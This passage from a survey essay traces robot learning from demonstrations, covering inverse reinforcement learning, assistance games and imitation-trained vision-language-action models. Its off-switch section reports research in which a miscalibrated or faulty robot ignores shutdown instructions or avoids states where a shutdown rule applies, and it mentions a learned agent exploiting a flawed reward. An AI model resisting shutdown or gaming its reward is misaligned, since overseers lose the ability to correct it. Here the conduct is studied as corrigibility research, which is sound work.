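Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid the constant supervision. Their method, T-REX, starts with a few poor demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It cuts many short clips from them and trains a neural network to give higher total reward to clips from the better demonstrations. A reinforcement learning program then maximises that reward. The idea is that whatever improves between a bad attempt and a mediocre one will often keep improving beyond the best attempt in the set.

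Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, and the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. The table compares T-REX with a form of behavioural cloning that learns only from the screen, and with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that they class as IRL.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
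|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four it more than doubled the demonstration's score. In the eighth, Hero, it scored zero. Its very high score in Q\*bert is less impressive than it looks, because the learned reward matched the true one poorly and the program had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones.

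Rankings from real people were much less accurate. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the videos, the workers' combined judgments agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. So the method tolerates considerable error in the judgments, although these experiments used games rather than physical robots.

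### Rankings nobody has to make

The human judge can also be left out. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could learn from the attempts of a gradually improving program if it assumed that later attempts were better. A successor, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random movement to it, and assumes that noisier attempts are worse.

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) found a flaw in D-REX. It uses only the order of the noise levels, so given attempts at 0%, 1% and 100% noise, it places the 1% attempt halfway between the other two, just as it would a 50% attempt. In their tests on games and simulated robots, performance usually fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased. Their method estimates that curve and trains the reward to match it. On three simulated robots,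 the learned reward correlated with the true one at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work.

They also tried it on a physical robot, which learned a topspin stroke in table tennis. Its returns were 32% faster than those in the user's demonstrations and had 40% more topspin. This is good evidence that a robot can surpass its teacher without anyone ranking the attempts. But table tennis suits the method, since random movement reliably makes a stroke worse. In the living room, random movement would sometimes take the robot behind the sofa, and the algorithm would rate those attempts lower because they were noisy, so the robot would probably keep the owner's mistake.

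Kim and colleagues' approach suits demonstrators who are good at different things. If one member of a household cleans the kitchen well and another the bathroom, ranking them would not help, because neither is better overall. The algorithm instead receives, for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible performance. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Kim and colleagues prove that several such people can be enough to recover the right rewards, if together they rule out the wrong ones.

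They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the true best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits a reward to what the demonstrators do most often, and most of them missed most of the shortcuts.

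The main difficulty is that somebody has to supply the upper limits. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. The demonstrators also need different weaknesses. If everyone in the household thinks the robot is too wide for the gap, their combined demonstrations won't show that they want the floor behind the sofa clean. Any of them could still say so when shown the two recordings.

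## Did letting the human and the robot cooperate solve the problem?

An owner who knows that her robot is learning from her can show it what matters, stop it when it goes wrong and answer its questions, instead of only carrying out the task while it watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this cooperation into the theory in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which researchers now usually call an assistance game. CIRL explains well why a robot should ask questions and accept correction. But the games turned out to be very hard to solve, and the good behaviour depends on the robot starting out with the right kind of uncertainty.

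### One reward, two players

CIRL is a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world. It has the parts of a Markov decision process, except that there are two sets of actions, and the reward function contains an unknown, θ, which stands for what the human wants. Play goes like this:

1. Chance picks the starting state and θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know how likely each value was.
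2. Both players see the current state, and each picks an action.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot sees what the human did, but not how much reward it earned.
4. The world moves to its next state, and play returns to step 2.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although nobody programmed them to do so.

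Planning for two players who each have private information is extremely hard in general. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single planner. This planner is an imaginary coordinator who, like the robot, cannot see θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her θ, and the coordinator uses that action to update the probabilities for θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner cannot see part of the state. The robot therefore needs only the present state and its current probabilities for θ, not a record of the whole history.

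### Why a good teacher does not simply do the task

IRL normally assumes that the demonstrator acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that she can do better. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

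Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act as if alone learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 immediately, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

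"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared ordinary expert demonstrations with demonstrations meant to teach, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions of either 3 or 10 features. The robot watched for the first half of each run, inferred a reward by maximum entropy IRL, and then acted alone from a random position. In the paper's example, the ordinary expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map, while the teaching demonstrator visits both good areas. Teaching did better on all three of the paper's measures, including how much reward the robot later lost through its errors.

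The demonstrators in this experiment were programs that knew exactly how the robot would interpret their demonstrations, whereas a real owner would have to guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow an agreed plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the theory may help train people to be better teachers.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts the off switch

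A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people switching it off because, as Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

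Let U be what the action is worth to her, and π(U) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is what the robot expects to earn by waiting, and the second is the best it can expect without her.

For example, a vacuum robot finds a slip of paper under a desk. Sucking it up is worth 10 if the slip is rubbish and −20 if it is a receipt the owner needs.

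| Robot's confidence that the slip is rubbish | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is 80% confident, it should wait even for an owner who sometimes errs, because if she presses the switch, the slip is probably a receipt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than not waiting, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is already certain learns nothing from her choice, so it has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake. With the owner who errs one time in ten, the robot stops waiting once its confidence passes about 95%.

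This is sometimes the right result. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would limit its usefulness, because it would ask about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but reduced what it achieved, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

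### What happens when the robot is wrongly certain

Suppose one slip in five is really a receipt, but the robot's prior makes it 99% confident that each slip is rubbish. It will calculate that acting is worth 9.7 and that waiting for its owner, who sometimes makes mistakes, is worth 8.9, so it will act without waiting for her. At the true odds, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6.8.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed games in which a programming error has this effect. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a hidden parameter θ. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the −50 into 54. A robot with the error calculates that the risky action is better whatever θ is. Nothing the person says about θ can change its choice, so it ignores her instruction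 to shut down. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game, which is more than the person can gain from the other 95%.

Carey then gave the robot a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. With that rule the person could earn an average of 0.9 points, but only if the robot could not avoid the states in which the rule applied. When the faulty robot could avoid those states, it did. Carey concluded that it is safer to rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on an entire prior and reward function being free of errors.

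Later theory also attaches conditions to the result. *Human Control* (2023) gives four assumptions under which a CIRL system will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. The second will often fail in a house, where the owner may have just read a letter that the robot hasn't seen. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, in a different model, that if the person is not fully rational, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

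Russell's centre accepted the main objection. In *Progress Report* (2020), Russell and the centre's staff write that a system with a wrong prior may come to believe that it already knows people's preferences perfectly, and "can still resist shutdown". They also call errors in the model "somewhat inevitable" when a robot learns preferences from people's physical behaviour.

The centre's researchers had also studied how a robot might get the right uncertainty. In inverse reward design, which dates from 2017, a designer still writes a reward function by hand, but the robot treats it only as evidence about the true reward. Russell explains that the written reward is probably about right in the situations the robot trained on, but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, a designer might test a vacuum robot only on hard floors and write a reward that doesn't mention rugs. An ordinary robot would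 then act as if rugs didn't matter. A robot using inverse reward design would account for the possibility that driving over a fringed rug is very bad, and go round it if the detour is short.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, the experiments showed that this reduced the harm from badly specified rewards. However, the method starts from a set of possible true rewards, and that prior can also be wrong. If no reward in the set covers rugs, the robot will drive over them as before.

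### Why the games stayed small

Exact solutions take so much computation mainly because the coordinator has so many possible rules. If the human has four actions and θ has ten possible values, the planner must consider 4¹⁰ rules, or about a million, at every step. Each additional value of θ multiplies that number by four.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used the fact that the human already knows the reward to change how a planner works out a situation's value from the situations that may follow. Their method still finds the best solution and no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

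Even so, the planner has to consider every set of probabilities the robot might hold. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier experiments as small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible rewards and unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

In its report of 30 September 2020, the Berkeley centre said it was "in only the first phase" of developing the approach into a practical and safe framework. Russell thought that most AI researchers were unlikely to give up fixed objectives until they had convincing evidence that something else worked in practice. He listed recommender systems, digital assistants and personal robots among the possible demonstrations. Twenty years after Ng and Russell's paper, one of his open questions was still when it is better for a system to learn preferences than to imitate behaviour.

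### A Minecraft assistant

AssistanceZero is an algorithm for solving much larger assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on a game in which a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the person can see the plan, so the assistant has to work out from her actions what to build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each wrong one loses a point.

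Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It had to learn to guess the plan and act on the guess at the same time. Most early attempts to build were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built about 7% of the house.

Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching ahead with the help of a neural network. To search ahead, the program must know how much reward each move will bring and what will happen next, and in this game both depend on the human. So the network also predicts which block belongs in each position of the finished house and what the human will do next. In the same test, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 block placements and removals instead of 200.

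The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The model they chose combined behavioural cloning with search, so this assistance game still relied on copying human behaviour to model the human.

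They then compared the assistant with two others trained by imitation. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions. The other started from that model and also learned to copy an expert human assistant. The table gives the results with the chosen human model.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Human placements and removals |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
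| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also copies an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people also took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. For helpfulness, they rated the copying assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after a person broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them.

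These results are good evidence that an assistance game can work with a very large number of possible goals. They are weaker evidence against imitation, because the recordings of the expert assistant came from only about nine sessions. The assistant also had a great advantage over a household robot, because it knew from the start that the person wanted a house made of blocks and how many points each block was worth, and the only thing it didn't know was the plan.

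### The record up to 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and learn as they go. Its algorithms run efficiently and, over many rounds, guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

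In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify one such class of games, in which a single human action can reveal the goal. Their example is a building task with two candidate shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape the person wants, while for the other shape a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. Suppose the robot starts with 25% confidence in the right shape, and the person places a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that half the people building the other shape would have done the same, so its confidence rises only to 40% and it completes the wrong shape. If its initial confidence is below a third, nothing the person does can prevent this.

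Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes instead that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by building upwards, so a block at the side shows which shape she wants. Other researchers have objected that such a robot may go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it still responds more readily to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. They also say that general assistance games still need too much computing for practical use.

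No paper on assistance games since mid-2025 appears to describe one running on a physical robot. No product is known to be built on an assistance game either, although companies disclose little about how they train their systems.

The fifth claim was that machines would treat their objective as uncertain and learn more about it while working with people. AssistanceZero does much of this inside Minecraft. It keeps probabilities for each part of the plan and revises them when the person objects, but it can't ask questions. The claim has little support so far for working robots. It has held up better as advice, since the off-switch argument is sound when the robot's uncertainty is right. But a builder who mainly wants a robot to stop when told can fit a hard-coded switch, which is much cheaper and doesn't require the robot to be uncertain.

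## What did demonstrations cost, and why did robots come to copy them directly?

To use IRL on a robot, researchers needed demonstrations, a list of features, and enough computing or practice time to solve one reinforcement learning problem after another. Assistance games required even more planning. Behavioural cloning needs only the demonstrations. From 2016 researchers used neural networks to reduce IRL's need for hand-listed features and for computing or practice time, with some success. Meanwhile robot builders found that a policy trained to copy a very large collection of demonstrations could work without a reward.

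### What IRL cost

People usually demonstrate a task to a robot arm in one of two ways. In hand guidance, a person moves the arm through the task by hand. In remote control, or teleoperation, the person controls it from a distance, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. Hand guidance needs little equipment, but the person is usually in the robot's camera view, so the recorded images differ from what the cameras will show when the robot works alone. Remote control avoids this problem and records images and commands in the form a policy needs. A demonstration costs the same whether an algorithm infers a reward from it or copies it, so IRL saves money only if it needs fewer demonstrations.

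Engineers had to spend time designing features. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lists some that earlier projects relied on. A table tennis project used the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow. For a robot that had to swing a ball into a cup, the features included an indicator of success, which is already most of a reward function.

The third difficulty was computation, because each round of Abbeel and Ng's loop needs a new best policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) says that many IRL algorithms need an extreme amount of computation because they run reinforcement learning inside a loop like this one. Thirty rounds were practical for a simulated car, but a physical robot has to practise if nobody has a good model of how it and its surroundings respond. If a vacuum robot needed 100 ten-minute runs to find the best policy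 for each reward estimate, 30 rounds would take 500 hours, and most of that time would be spent practising for rewards that the algorithm later rejected.

### Learning the cost while practising

Finn and colleagues reorganised the loop. They started from maximum entropy IRL, where calculating Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, means taking every possible path into account. Ziebart and colleagues could do this on a road map, but it is impractical for an arm that can move freely and touch things. Guided cost learning estimates Z from the robot's own attempts. It trains a neural network c, which gives each run τ a total cost, to make this quantity small:

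L = average of c(τ) over the demonstrations + log [average of exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) over the attempts]

The first term lowers the cost of what the person did. The second raises the cost of any attempt that the network currently rates as cheap. Here q(τ) is how likely the robot was to make that attempt, and dividing by it corrects for the robot trying some movements more often than others. Training goes as follows:

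1. Fit a rough controller to the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot make a few attempts (five at a time in the simulated tests).
3. Update the cost network, using all the attempts so far.
4. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost, without letting it change too fast, and return to step 2.

The robot therefore searches for a good policy once, over the whole of training, instead of starting a full search for every new estimate.

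The network took the robot's position and speed directly as input, so nobody had to design features. But a flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, and Finn and colleagues had to add two preferences to narrow them down. The cost should change smoothly during a run, and it should fall steadily during a demonstration. The second preference brought back some human knowledge about the task, because it suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal. It would suit wiping a table less well, since a person wiping properly keeps returning to the same place.

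They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 hand-guided demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot had to put a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack, and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using a camera to find the second cup. They had also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate, which is slight evidence that demonstrating a task can be easier than specifying it.

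| Task | Policy learned together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost | Earlier IRL method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% | 10% |

These were impressive results for 2016, and a simpler cost function without the neural network never succeeded at pouring. Finn and colleagues got 84.7% by letting the robot learn the cost function and the policy together for each new cup position. When they reused a finished cost function in a new position, the robot succeeded only 34% of the time, which counts against IRL. They thought this was because the demonstrations covered only a few of the ways the task can vary, so the learned cost function explained the behaviour only near the examples. They wrote that one could still learn from demonstration by keeping the policy and discarding the cost function, whereas Ng and Russell had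 expected the reward to be the part worth keeping.

The method also could not yet learn a cost function from raw camera images. Finn and colleagues tried this but found that the demonstrations left too much undetermined. For the pouring task, they first trained a separate network to reduce each image to a few points.

### Giving up the reward

Ho and Ermon asked why an algorithm should learn a cost at all when the aim is to act like the expert. A cost explains her behaviour but does not tell the robot what to do. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

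ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the chance that the policy is in state s at step t. Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the result amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The measure of closeness depends on which cost functions the algorithm allows. If it allows only weighted sums of features, as Abbeel and Ng's does, the policy has to match only the expert's feature totals. If it allows every possible cost function without favoring any, the policy has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly in every state. An algorithm can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly, without first learning a cost function.

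Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this with two neural networks, a policy and a classifier, D. The classifier takes a state and an action and estimates the chance that they came from the robot and not the expert. Training alternates between improving the classifier's ability to tell the two apart and adjusting the policy to minimise log D, which favours behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert.

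Suppose a vacuum robot turns left at the sofa three times as often as its owner would, and right a third as often. A perfect classifier gives a left turn a 0.75 probability of being the robot's, for a cost of −0.29, and a right turn 0.25, for a cost of −1.39. The robot is trained to lower its cost, so it starts to turn right more often. Once it behaves just as she does, the classifier can't distinguish its actions from hers and gives every action 0.5.

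Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest, in which a humanoid figure learned to walk, GAIL matched the expert with every size of data set they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, reaching a target with a simple arm.

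GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice by the robot, about as much as reinforcement learning would have needed with the true reward. That is tolerable in a simulator but much less so when a robot is handling real plates. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) was one attempt to reduce the amount of practice. GAIL also leaves the robot without a reward it can use for planning, because the classifier ends up giving 0.5 to everything. If somebody moves the sofa, the robot can't use a learned reward to make a new plan and has to rely on its existing policy.

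### An attempt to keep the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the efficiency of GAIL with a reward that would still work in a new environment. The obstacle was that an unrestricted network tends to learn a heavily shaped reward, which gives each action points for matching what the expert would do. With such a reward, a robot in a new setting keeps imitating the expert's old movements.

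Their method, AIRL, gives shaping a network of its own. The classifier now estimates the chance that a move came from the expert, and it has to take this form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The network g is the reward. Its only input is the state, so it cannot reward a particular action, such as turning left. The network h acts as the potential and can absorb the shaping. After training, the researchers keep g and discard h. Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the possible transitions link all the states in a particular way.

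They then ran something close to a fair test of the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. In a simulator, they taught a four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They used a learned reward to train a new policy in the damaged body, and compared this with taking a policy that GAIL had learned in the healthy body and running it in the damaged one without retraining. The scores are averages over five runs.

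| What the damaged ant had | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward, with new training | 315.5 |
| The reward from AIRL, with new training | 130.3 |
| The reward from an earlier adversarial method, with new training | −43.4 |
| The policy from GAIL, with no new training | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face the way it was going and crawled with its back legs, which no demonstration had shown. The copied policy didn't move the ant forwards at all. In a second test, the opening in a maze moved from one side to the other, and only AIRL reached the goal consistently.

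This is the best evidence so far for Ng and Russell's claim, but it has limits. The ant trained on AIRL's reward scored only 41% of what was possible with the true reward. It was also retrained in the damaged body, while the copied policy was not, so the result shows that a reward is useful to a robot that can practise again. Restricting the reward to states also lowered scores when no transfer was involved. On a simulated running animal called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not.

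Fu and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown IRL working on tasks as complex as those that direct imitation could handle. Three years later, *oIRL* (2020), which builds on AIRL, still describes learned rewards as generally tied to the environment they were learned in, and therefore not transferable to others.

### From thirty demonstrations to a million

Ho and Ermon dismissed behavioural cloning in 2016 because it tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. The objection was sound for a university laboratory with 30 demonstrations, but it mattered less to a company that could pay people to operate robots all day.

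In December 2022, Google described RT-1, a policy trained on about 130,000 demonstrations that operators had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. The demonstrations covered more than 700 instructions, mostly for picking up, moving and putting away objects in office kitchens. The policy mapped camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. It carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of a set of new ones.

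In 2023 Google built RT-2 by training a vision-language model to produce robot movements as if they were words. Google called this a vision-language-action model (VLA), a name still in use. Most of the robot demonstrations were those used for RT-1, but the model had already learned from the web what many things look like and what people call them. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, against 32% for RT-1.

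Few laboratories could run 13 robots for 17 months to collect demonstrations, so 21 institutions pooled their data. Their collection, Open X-Embodiment, appeared later in 2023 with over a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. Demonstrations on one robot turned out to be useful for training another. In laboratories with little data of their own, an RT-1 model trained on the shared collection succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had built for their own robots.

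Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has since carried the approach further. Its first general policy, π0, came out in October 2024 after training on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or five years of work for one operator at 2,000 hours a year. The company says that π0.5, from April 2025, could control a wheeled robot with arms to clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. By November 2025 the company's training data included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, compared with the two minutes that Abbeel and Ng's simulated driver had needed.

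Other leading systems announced in 2025, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, Nvidia's GR00T and the humanoid maker Figure's Helix, are also VLAs that learned to act mainly by imitation.

The π models show how such a policy works. Several times a second it receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and it produces a short sequence of movements. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the movements in the recordings:

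maximise the average of log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the recorded sequence of movements, o is what the robot's cameras and joints registered, and C is the context, such as "open the fridge door". This is behavioural cloning with a richer input. If half the demonstrators go round an armchair on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will drive into it. To avoid this, the π models add flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into a movement, so the robot can go left on one occasion and right on another.

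### Why copying won

Cloning has no inner loop, so a computer can learn from existing recordings without moving a robot. A bad first version of the network breaks nothing until somebody tries it out. GAIL and guided cost learning had reduced the amount of practice that imitation required, but neither could eliminate it.

Cloning also trains a policy to match a fixed set of recordings, so adding more data or a larger network usually helps and rarely makes training collapse. In adversarial methods, the policy and the classifier change together, and each can destabilize the other. Fu and colleagues found that the adversarial method before theirs worked on only the simplest of four standard tasks. Guided cost learning had a related problem, because its objective could diverge to infinity unless the researchers mixed the demonstrations in with the robot's attempts.

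A copying algorithm also doesn't have to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. It needs only the demonstrated action, which all of those rewards recommend in the demonstrated situation. In a new situation, such as when a child gate blocks the kitchen, the rewards can recommend different actions, and a cloned robot will do whatever its network happens to produce. Robot builders reduce the number of new situations by recording in more homes, with more furniture in more places, which would have seemed absurdly expensive in 2004.

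The last advantage is that tasks can be specified in language. Ng and Russell had valued the reward as a succinct and transferable definition of the task, but "put the plate in the rack" is shorter and means the same thing in another kitchen or for another robot. A VLA takes the instruction when the robot starts work, so one policy can serve hundreds of tasks, and their demonstrations can be pooled. IRL in its usual form would infer a separate reward for each task and then need a separate policy to pursue it. An instruction doesn't specify how gently to set the plate down, as a good reward would, but the policy learns this from the demonstrations.

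None of this proves that IRL would have done worse with the same million episodes. No published test seems to compare the two methods on that much data. Robot builders had a simple method that kept improving as they added data, so they had little reason to run the comparison.

### Practice after imitation

The old objections to cloning still apply. A π model sends 50 commands a second, so a five-minute task takes 15,000. A small error puts the robot in a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, where another error is more likely, and in the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call this a known weakness of imitation and add that a copied policy can at best match its demonstrations. People are usually much slower at folding a shirt with two remote-controlled robot arms than by hand, and a policy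 trained on their demonstrations learns the slower pace.

Amin and colleagues, who work at Physical Intelligence, therefore brought reinforcement learning back after imitation. Their method goes like this:

1. Train a VLA on the company's whole collection of demonstrations, then on demonstrations of the task in question.
2. Let the robot try the task many times. In some attempts an operator watches and takes over when it goes wrong.
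3. Have people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Train a second network to look at the camera images and predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds.
5. Use those predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected, and retrain the policy with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input.

Suppose the second network predicts that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The predicted remaining time fell by 100 steps in only 50, so those steps have an advantage of +50. Corrections by an operator always count as positive, on the assumption that they are good actions. The method keeps bad attempts in the training data because the policy can learn to recognize them without repeating them. When the robot is deployed, its input contains "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of action that led to good results in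 the training data.

The reward in these calculations subtracts one point for each step and a large fixed penalty for a failure. Engineers wrote this rule by hand and use it for every task. Only the criterion for success changes between tasks such as making coffee and folding a shirt, and people judge whether each attempt meets it. Some researchers now ask vision-language models to judge instead. So no algorithm infers the reward for this training from demonstrations. The second network does learn from demonstrations, but it estimates how near the robot is to a goal that people have already defined.

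On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many attempts per hour as it had before this practice, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry. Amin and colleagues ran it for 13 hours making coffee, and for more than two hours folding clothes in a home that was new to it. The company ran these tests itself, although a favourable 13-hour run is harder to select than a favourable short video.

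The robots needed a modest amount of practice. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and the number folded per hour rose by about half. In another test, the researchers counted a shirt as a failure unless its collar faced up, and they laid it out in a way that had often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Someone who wants the collar up can therefore get it by rejecting shirts with the collar down, without folding any herself or stating how much the collar matters compared with speed.

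Practice from scratch would have failed on tasks like these, because a robot that moves at random never makes an espresso and so is never marked successful. Imitating demonstrations first gets it close enough to succeed some of the time. Ho and Ermon had similarly proposed in 2016 to start GAIL from a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

In *π0.7* (2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues trained the newest π model by imitation on demonstrations, failed attempts, runs by robots that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and videos of people doing chores. A network that copied all of this indiscriminately would copy the failures too, so they labelled each robot episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, the operator can ask for fast, high-quality work. Another network draws the scene as it should look a few moments later, which conveys details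 that are hard to put into words, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt.

Physical Intelligence reports that a single model matches specialists that had practised only one task. The model also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data, about as well as expert operators did on their first tries with that robot. Russell argued in 1998 that a reward would carry over to a different robot but a policy would not. Here a policy did carry over, after training on many robots. In its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the company claims only the "first signs" of a robot recombining its skills to do something new. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company credits the way it trained the model, not the design of the network.

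Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, two of the three researchers who developed guided cost learning, also helped build π\*0.6 and π0.7. Levine worked on AIRL as well. Both had already seen what IRL could do on a real robot arm when they chose to build these models on copied demonstrations.

### Robots in homes

The household robots that people own in large numbers are still vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. Their makers program most of their behavior, including how they map a room and plan a route across it, and owners adjust that behavior through an app.

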